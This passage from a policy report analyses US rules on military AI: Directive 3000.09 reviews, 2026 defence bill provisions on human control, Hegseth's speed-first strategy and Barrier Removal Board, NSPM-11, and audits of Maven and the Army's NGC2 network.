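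The independence of testing is another concern. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed permitting a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. According to a bill summary by PolicyRisk, its commander would be the main operational test authority for those systems. If the Autonomous Warfare Command took on that role, the organisation that wanted a weapon would also produce much of the evidence senior reviewers rely on. Its testers would understand drones well, but they would work for a commander whose mission is to field them quickly.

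A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, so legislators can attach conditions. Under the November memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The Pentagon might then be able to build much of the organisation without those conditions.

### Human control in the defence bill for 2027

The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, contains the most detailed proposal to put the directive's standards into law. The proposal largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also includes substantial parts of a separate bill on military AI by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

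The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail on what it involves. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic". These records would help investigators reconstruct an attack, which the current directive does not guarantee they can do.

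The committee would write the senior review into law and create a repository to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems worked in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

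NOTUS reports that the draft would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That could cover the program that recommends targets to an officer, which the directive does not cover. But the draft does not specify how much time, information or independence the officer would need, so a rushed approval might still satisfy it.

The House version is less prescriptive. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping a use of force. Those procedures would make it easier to hold a person to account after a strike, but would not by themselves preserve the data behind the decision.

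The Senate draft does not directly mention the existing waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive. In July 2026 the two versions were still committee drafts that the chambers had to reconcile. No enacted version appears to be public as of early December, so these provisions cannot yet be treated as binding.

### Whether the review is a real gate

On paper, Directive 3000.09 is much stronger than the voluntary toolkit. Named officials must approve a weapon twice, based on set evidence, and the Pentagon's own rules bar a programme from proceeding if they refuse. Waiving the review requires a decision by the Deputy Secretary and now a written notice to Congress. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version gave programme managers a clear procedure they could use. The review may also influence weapons that never undergo it, because a team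 can avoid the extra scrutiny by keeping an operator in charge of choosing targets.

That last effect is useful only if the team changes the weapon itself. If the weapon can still choose its own targets and only the manual forbids it, the team has avoided the review without removing the risk. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because the Pentagon does not publish its decisions on which weapons are exempt.

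The reviewers' independence is also limited. All of them work for the Pentagon, whose leadership wants AI in service quickly, and one of them, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also its chief technology officer. The reviewers may still reject weak proposals, since commanders do not want weapons that attack their own troops, but there is no public record of a refusal.

Secrecy about individual weapons is often reasonable, because details of how a weapon selects targets could help an enemy deceive it. Secrecy about the totals is harder to justify, because the Pentagon disclosed one in 2019, when it said that the number of weapons required to undergo the review was zero.

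## US orders of 2025 and 2026 that changed the rules

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so Pentagon leaders can change or remove the reviews it requires. The same is true of most American rules on military AI. Three changes in 2025 and 2026 needed no new law. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees realistic weapons testing. In January 2026 he issued a strategy that put speed first in the Pentagon's AI policy, and in June President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security.

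### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, ordering every part of the Pentagon to become "AI-first". In it, the Department of War (2026) announced seven "pace-setting projects" with monthly progress reports. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The demand for speed therefore applies to targeting as well as office work.

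Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also did not distinguish between an office assistant, where poor alignment might waste an hour, and a program that recommends targets, where it could send a bomb to the wrong building.

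Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The five principles of 2020 dealt largely with judgement, records, testing and the ability to switch a system off. Under the new definition, models must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth did not repeal or mention the five principles.

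The second part of the definition is meant to bind suppliers through their contracts. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A company that accepts such a clause cannot use its terms of service to forbid lawful uses of its model, such as selecting targets. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic centred on limits of this kind.

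The clause settles who may restrict a model but adds no safeguard. *Governance as a “Blocker”* points out that it shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. That leaves only the law and the Pentagon's own rules as limits. Because Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon rule and not a law, a use that broke it might arguably still be "lawful", and the supplier would then have no grounds to object.

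CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" to enforce the first part of the definition. Hegseth did not define objectivity either. A tester can check a model's answer to a factual question against a reliable source, but targeting also involves judgements on which competent officers disagree. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked in the institute's *Tech leader* what objectivity would mean when a model is "recommending targeting priorities".

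Objectivity is to be a "primary procurement criterion", and so is a supplier's ability to put its latest models into service within 30 days of their public release. Neither auditability nor failure-mode disclosure is a primary criterion. The 30-day target is also far shorter than the time an authorisation to operate usually takes.

Newer models are often more capable and may make fewer mistakes, which supports the target. But a model that is better on average can be worse at a particular task, and the strategy sets no minimum amount of testing before a replacement goes into use. The incentives also favour speed. CDAO is to rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions.

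One provision would reduce fragile dependencies by requiring programme managers to insist on modular designs, with interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. The Pentagon could then replace one model without rebuilding the whole system. This provision is firmer than the British directive's provisions on supplier dependence.

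### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The under secretary for research and engineering set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements or refer obstacles to more senior officials. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes authorisations to operate, contracting, and test and evaluation. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

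The limit to non-statutory requirements follows from where the board gets its power:

1. Every rule has an author. CDAO wrote the Responsible AI Toolkit, a Deputy Secretary signed Directive 3000.09, and Congress passes statutes.
2. The Secretary has authority over CDAO and the Deputy Secretary, so he can cancel what they issued. He cannot cancel a statute, which only another statute can amend or repeal.
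3. The board acts on the Secretary's authority and cannot have more of it than he has. It can therefore set aside a Pentagon rule, but has to obey a statute unless Congress wrote a waiver into it.

Suppose the team building the invented vehicle detector asked the board for help. The answer would depend on the requirement.

| Requirement | Who imposed it | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
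| A SHIELD assessment from the toolkit | Nobody, because it is voluntary | The team can skip it without a waiver |
| An Army order making the assessment compulsory (hypothetical) | The Army | Yes |
| An authorisation to operate | Pentagon policy, based partly on information security law | Probably the Pentagon's own procedures, but not the legal duty to secure the network |
| A law that targeting software must log every recommendation (hypothetical) | Congress | No |

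Even a statute may protect less than it seems to, because Congress often leaves the details to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. One requires the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to formulate policy. But any policy the committee writes is a Pentagon rule, which the board could waive unless the act itself makes compliance compulsory.

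Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards to replace the one removed when the board grants a waiver. The strategy also sets no criteria for granting a waiver, no time limit and no duty to publish. By contrast, a waiver of the senior review for an autonomous weapon now requires written notice to Congress. It is unclear whether the board could also waive that review, since the directive has its own procedure.

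No waiver by the board appears to be public. The board may have granted none or kept its decisions internal. It also lacks independence, because the under secretary who controls it leads the push for new technology and, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), is accountable for the outcomes.

### The cut to the operational test office

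The Pentagon can't waive operational testing that the law requires, but it can cut the staff who oversee it. Federal law bars major weapon programmes from full-rate production until they have completed this testing, in which ordinary users try a system in realistic conditions. CBS News describes the rule more broadly, saying that no weapon system can go into full production without approval from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E oversees the services' tests and reports to both Congress and the Secretary.

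In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, CBS News reported 118 civilians, and GAO's later review found 126 authorised civilian posts. These figures probably differ because some count people in post and others count authorised posts. They put the civilian cut between 63% and 76%. Hegseth also allowed the office 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ordered contractor support to end within seven days, although the office's leaders could ask for a review of contractors they considered necessary.

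Hegseth's stated reason for the cut was efficiency. He wrote that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He expected to save $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cut could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. Seven months later, the distinction between statutory and non-statutory work appeared again in the board's powers.

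A year after the cut, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. The office's staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

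The figure of 15 out of 110 does not measure how much of the gap the cut caused, and there appears to be no published measure of the cut's effect on AI testing. But AI adds to the work of an office that already has too few specialists. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E wrote that testing facilities, procedures and staff must keep pace with autonomy and AI, including in kill chains that use them.

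### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Like Hegseth's January strategy, it requires faster adoption of AI, but its "assurance" and "accountability" pillars contain more about control than anything in that strategy.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt has four qualities. In the text published by the White House, they come to this:

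- Reliability: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness: it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including conditions it was not intended for.
- Steerability: people can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor its "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action as needed.

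Robustness goes further than the 2020 "reliable" principle, which covers testing only within a system's defined uses. The vehicle detector, built for the desert, would also have to cope with snow. Controllability is close to human oversight and, unlike the 2020 principles, covers outcomes. But a unit could closely monitor a running system and still keep no record that would let an investigator reconstruct a strike. Steerability helps against erratic software but not against a bad order, since a steerable system pursues whatever objectives its users choose.

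The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to disable, degrade or materially modify a system on which a mission depends without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on secret modifications would help auditors establish which version was in use. But if a model runs on the supplier's own computers, a contract clause can only forbid the supplier to switch it off. The government would have to run the model itself to remove that capability.

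The accountability pillar bans the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for Americans' civil liberties and privacy. Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". The pillar adds nothing specific to the law of war and military discipline, which govern who answers for a mistaken strike abroad.

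Trump then gave the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods for AI in national security. He gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a governance policy with reporting requirements. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider cannot sue if these officials do nothing.

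### The repealed guidance

One sentence of NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". President Biden had signed NSM-25 in October 2024, along with a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

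Another rule barred the armed forces from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an air strike unless the AI had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained people who were responsible for the estimates. It was one of the few public American rules aimed at software that only advises on a strike.

For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train operators, guard against over-reliance on the system and monitor it in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices, but had to justify the waiver in writing and track it. Hegseth's strategy does not explicitly require the Barrier Removal Board to do either.

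It is unclear how closely agencies had followed the framework, which was executive policy and so could be repealed as easily as Hegseth's strategy could be. The Senate committee's draft ban on using AI for nuclear launch decisions would put part of one of the framework's prohibitions into law. The governance policy Trump ordered could restore other parts of the framework. It is meant to resemble the rules for civilian agencies, but only "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI.

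### Which deadlines the officials met

Little of what the two memoranda ordered was visible to the public by early December 2026.

| Order | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for model objectivity | 9 April | None known |
| "Any lawful use" language in AI contracts | 8 July | No standard clause known; similar terms in some agreements |
| Governance policy for national security systems | 3 September | None known |
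| Classified annex to NSPM-11 | 3 September | Secret, so outsiders cannot check |
| TEVV methods | 3 October | None known; officials may keep them secret |

Officials may have met some of these deadlines in private. Compliance is hardest to judge for the contract clause. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operational purposes, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Some suppliers therefore seem to have accepted terms of this kind, but there is no public evidence that every new AI contract contains them.

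Outsiders can rarely check whether the rules are enforced, because they seldom see the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover agreements from July 2025 and later amendments. Many are heavily redacted, and they include only one contract for work on a classified network.

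The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, worked more openly. It asked for comments on its draft terms for language models and then removed a requirement that the models produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", a change the privacy group EPIC (2026) welcomed. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the resulting policy incorporates some of the comments and that buyers can use it immediately.

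The closest public result on objectivity is the set of contract templates the Pentagon issued in October. The templates implement a budget office memorandum, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires such terms in new purchases of language models. According to Harper, compliance with the White House principles behind the templates is mandatory, but each Pentagon component can adapt the wording to the context and risk of a purchase.

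These terms could help an auditor because they require suppliers to disclose how they built, trained and modified a model. But Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memorandum excludes the Pentagon's national security systems. A targeting program on a classified network would probably be exempt unless the Pentagon chose to apply the terms anyway.

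### The case for speed and the case against

The administration argues that delay is itself dangerous. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. If so, a six-month wait for a signature leaves troops and civilians without that protection while adversaries field their own systems. The fact sheet also claims that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, though it does not explain how. On accountability, the administration relies on the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to the troops.

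Some specialists saw merit in Trump's approach. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 was not "a dramatic break" and emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations gave a mixed assessment in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* and set out what Congress should do next.

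Other critics were harsher. EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticised Hegseth's strategy for treating speed and governance as a zero-sum choice, which makes oversight an exception to negotiate rather than the starting point.

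That criticism is stronger for some checks than for others. Waiting six months for a security approval is a real problem, and accepting another office's valid approval, as Hegseth wants, could shorten the wait without much loss of safety. No reorganisation can eliminate all the time that testing takes. Record-keeping, however, adds almost no delay to a strike, because software can store each recommendation and the officer's response automatically. Neither memorandum explicitly requires such records, although the administration's argument depends on them. A commander can hardly answer for a decision if nobody can establish what the system recommended.

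## Buying Maven and the Army's new command network

Software can keep records cheaply, but a supplier may not build this in unless the buyer asks. Two American purchases show what buyers asked for in practice. Auditors examined contracts for Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, years after the Pentagon had signed the first ones. An Army security official examined a new command network seven weeks after the Army announced the agreement to build it. In both cases the Pentagon had put speed ahead of control. The Army said within about a month that it had reduced several of the network's security risks, whereas Maven's managers were still adding performance requirements to contracts years after the programme began.

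### Two systems called Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to reduce the time analysts spent watching surveillance footage. Around 2022 the Pentagon started to divide the work, and two systems now share the name. NGA Maven belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the government. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software, which NATO also bought. Breaking Defense describes NGA Maven as an imagery analysis tool and the Maven Smart System as a package for "all-source analysis", which combines imagery with other kinds of intelligence.

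DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, gave in March 2026. A user clicks on an object on a display that combines several data feeds. The object becomes a "detection" and moves into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps the user find the best aircraft or weapon for the attack. Once the user has chosen one, they can order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

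The Maven Smart System supports almost the whole kill chain. It would not normally need a senior review under Directive 3000.09, because a person still selects the target and orders the strike.

NGA shares its models and detections with military commands for use in their own tools, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. An investigator might therefore need NGA's records to identify the model that labelled an object, and the Maven Smart System's records to establish what the officer saw and chose.

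The two systems also save a great deal of labour. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said an Army targeting cell of 20 people, using both Mavens, had matched or exceeded the performance of a celebrated 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war of 2003. If the smaller cell handled a similar number of targets, each person had far more recommendations to check.

### How the contracts grew

Palantir's share of Maven grew through a series of awards, not one large competition for a finished system.

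| Date | Step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract for the Maven Smart System prototype, at first for five combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations) | $480 million |
| Later in 2024 | Follow-on expansion | About $100 million |
| May 2025 | Higher ceiling on the May 2024 contract | $795 million more |
| 2025 | Army enterprise agreement covering Palantir's data and software products | Up to $10 billion over a decade |
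| March 2026 | Order to make the system a programme of record | No figure |
| Fiscal year 2027 | Budget request to give more users access | More than $1.5 billion |

In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling, the most it may spend, to nearly $1.3 billion and kept the end date of May 2029, according to Maher (2025) in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) describes the 2024 expansion and the Army agreement. Vincent (2026) reports the budget request in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. The request alone exceeds the ceiling the Pentagon had set for the five-year contract.

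The number of users has grown even faster than the budget. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that about 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of that growth followed the start of the war with Iran.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the change to a programme of record, to be completed by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Feinberg wrote that the new status would also "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. The promise is useful, but it came after several commands had used the system in real conflicts.

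Training was late too. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the Maven Smart System had no formalised training because it was not a programme of record. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco also argued that Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure", and that becoming a programme of record might stifle innovation. Both points may be right, because loose rules let users and engineers improve the software quickly but also left commands to decide for themselves how well an operator had to understand it. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced that it completed the change by the deadline.

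### What auditors found in the Maven contracts

The Pentagon's inspector general examined the original Project Maven in January 2022. The project then had contracts with ECS Federal and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covered whether officials had monitored this work according to the purchasing rules. MeriTalk reports that officials had followed the rules but had not documented how they monitored the work.

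The Maven team passed the inspector general's inspection, but its success depended on what particular people knew. The inspector general warned that oversight could lapse as the programme grew and staff moved on, according to Defense One (2022). Other AI programmes might also not benefit from what the team had learned. The inspector general recommended that the team formalise its procedures, and that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider which of them belonged in policy for other programmes (C4ISRNET's *Inspector general criticizes documentation on Pentagon’s artificial intelligence project* (2022)).

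Four years later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined what the contracts required in 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. They chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so the results cannot be generalised to all federal AI.

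Four of the purchases were Pentagon systems:

- NGA Maven, which finds potential targets in imagery for people to assess;
- Cyclops, which improves targeting for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle;
- Project Linchpin, the Army's infrastructure for developing and testing AI;
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot.

GAO reviewed NGA Maven, not Palantir's Maven Smart System, so its findings do not establish what the Palantir contract contains. NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Suppliers were supposed to deliver improvements every week, but the officials found that they could not enforce this because the contracts lacked clear requirements.

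The invented vehicle detector from the toolkit section shows why. Its first version labelled 31 of 2,000 civilian vehicles as missile launchers. If the contract had asked only for "software that identifies missile launchers in drone video", the supplier could have argued that it had delivered that, and the buyer would have had a weak case for rejecting the product. A contract that set the 0.5% threshold and described the test would have given the buyer clear grounds to reject it.

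There was a case for loose requirements at the start, because in 2017 the Pentagon had little experience of what such models could do, and a badly chosen performance target could have tied suppliers to the wrong problem. Maven's managers also gave small contracts to several AI companies to test their products before making larger commitments. They made the AI requirements in later contracts increasingly specific, and told GAO that they were adding metrics and model performance requirements before awarding the next ones.

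Even so, the correction was slow. NGA Maven became a programme of record in November 2023, after nine months of work on requirements and approvals (Defense Daily). Yet its managers were still putting performance requirements into contracts during GAO's review, which began in October 2024. Evidently, a programme's requirements can be approved before its suppliers are contractually required to meet them. The new metrics are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the rate at which a model mistakes civilians for targets.

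Data rights, which determine who may use, copy, examine or share a contract's data and software, were another difficulty. NGA held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff to work out which rights the government needed to keep future contracts competitive. Afterwards, officials said they still needed more training on the relevant clauses. Some officials with experience of mature AI programmes told GAO that owning the data matters more than acquiring the algorithm. A new supplier can train another model on the same data, but may have to start again without it.

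Suppliers' proposals for Cyclops included a licence price of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and began looking for cheaper licences. It could do so because it had not yet committed itself to the software. If its vehicles had already depended on the software, it would have had much less room to bargain.

### Lessons that officials did not write down

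No Pentagon policy required Maven's managers to record these lessons for other buyers. GAO's review illustrates the risk with an example from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which used a model to assess building damage in aerial images. FEMA staff found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, and colleagues using the contract elsewhere might not have known about the problem.

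Failing to share lessons from AI purchases would be a serious gap in disclosing how a targeting system fails. A unit that knew its detector confused buses with launchers in snow could tell the supplier and get a partial fix, but the next unit would have to discover the remaining errors itself. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared government repository, and the Pentagon agreed.

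In June 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and no timetable or concrete plan for writing any. GAO had also asked 13 private companies how they buy AI, and some stressed the need to consider intellectual property and data rights during contract negotiations. It recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own versions. The Pentagon agreed to all four recommendations.

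None of the four recommendations was complete when GAO last published an update on them, in the first half of 2025. GAO rated the department-wide recommendation "partially addressed" because CDAO had issued an AI adoption strategy and drafted a decision aid that was still under internal review. The three recommendations for the services remained open because the services were waiting for the department. The Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and the Air Force hoped to finish by January 2026.

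According to GAO, the acquisition toolkit that was to supply standard contract clauses was still in development in September 2025. Officials at every agency in the 2026 review said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI. The two reviews used different samples, so they do not measure a trend, but they suggest that the gap GAO identified in 2023 was still affecting buyers two years later.

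### Contract terms that make an audit possible

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), lists fairly detailed terms that agencies' AI contracts must or should contain. The table compares those terms with what someone investigating a strike would need.

| Term | What it would help an investigator establish | What M-25-22 asks for |
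|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, outputs and operators' responses | What the system recommended and what the operator did | No log of individual outputs; the agency must be able to monitor performance regularly |
| Test data and results | Whether the system was accurate enough in similar conditions | Independent evaluations must use the agency's own data, which the supplier should not see; the supplier must allow access and time for them |
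| Model versions | Which model produced the recommendation | Encourages performance standards for new versions and a return to the old one if a new one fails |
| Data rights | Whether the government may keep and examine the evidence | Contracts must set out each side's ownership and rights |
| Notice of changes | Whether earlier test results still applied | Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new AI features |

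These terms work best together. Suppose the vehicle detector's supplier replaced the tested model overnight and an analyst passed on a false label the next morning. A log would preserve the label, but an investigator who did not know about the replacement might rerun the video through the old model, get the right answer and blame the analyst. A version number in the log would prevent that mistake. To rerun the video on the new model, the investigator would also need a copy of it or the right to make the supplier run it.

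The memorandum's strongest provisions concern testing. If a supplier does its own testing, the agency must monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. Contracts also must not stop an agency from sharing a supplier's test methods and results internally. Such sharing would help one unit warn another about a weakness.

But the memorandum does not apply to AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system. Under federal law, these include systems for intelligence work, the command and control of military forces, and weapons. The memorandum's requirements also exclude the intelligence agencies, including NGA. The memorandum therefore almost certainly does not cover the two Mavens or the Army's new command network. It might cover an office chatbot on an unclassified Pentagon network, so the rules for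 software that drafts emails could be stricter than those for software that helps choose targets.

The Pentagon can copy the terms into its own contracts. It has more reason to do so when it uses other transaction agreements, which it often chooses for new technology. An ordinary federal contract includes many standard clauses by default, but in an other transaction agreement the official in charge has to decide which protections to include. If nobody asks for a right to test data, the agreement may not contain one.

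GAO has found that these agreements risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. The Pentagon used them in July 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The agreements attract suppliers that would otherwise avoid government work because of its accounting rules or treatment of intellectual property.

The effect of other transaction agreements on auditability depends on the negotiators. The agreements lack some default protections, but the example GAO gives is oversight of a supplier's costs, which would not help anyone reconstruct a strike. A well-prepared official could use the freedom of such an agreement to obtain better logs and testing rights than an ordinary commercial software contract would provide. GAO's review gives little reason to expect this to happen often, since officials at every agency reported too few technical experts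 and trouble defining contract terms.

### The Army's new command network

The Army bought the prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) through such an agreement. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. The Army chose a team led by Anduril, a company that makes drones and military software, in July 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists Palantir and Microsoft among the partners. The Army had tested NGC2 with a battalion that March and wanted a version for a division, which is many times larger.

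On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo on the security of the prototype. Chiulli was also its authorising official, who grants or refuses the authorisation to operate. The memo leaked to the press about a month later. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes these faults:

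- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted other companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment.
- One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

The last figures are less precise, because a vulnerability that needs assessment may turn out to be harmless. The first two faults are clearer. Together they meant someone could read secret information without permission and leave no trace. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes another passage in which Chiulli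 wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

The missing log is an auditability problem as well as a security one. If an officer had used the prototype to direct fire at the wrong place, investigators could not have relied on the prototype to show who had opened which data beforehand.

Yet the same prototype performed well in the field. Anduril announced that it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the award. In a live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers used it for 26 howitzer missions alongside crews with older equipment. Anduril reported that the crews with older equipment struggled with delays, while those using the prototype fired "digitally in seconds". Watching the exercise would not have led a commander to suspect that the system kept no record of its users.

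### Replies and repairs

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement is consistent with the memo's figures, which concern applications built by other companies, but it does not address the lack of access controls and logs in the system as a whole.

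Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security weaknesses. Pomerleau reports that the Army says it has mitigated several of the risks. If so, the check worked much as it should, because an official found the faults in a prototype before the Army had spread it to more units, and the Army acted on them.

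The Army has since changed how it checks the network. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of its command systems, said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Security teams also scan new software continuously, both as they add it and while soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command has tested the network's defences and passed its findings to the developers.

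The prototype has spread through exercises with the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, and the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes it as "ready to scale". All the public evidence of the repairs comes from the Army and the companies. There appears to be no public record of a later risk rating from the authorising official, or of an outside test of whether the network now logs its users' actions.

### Why a security official could force changes

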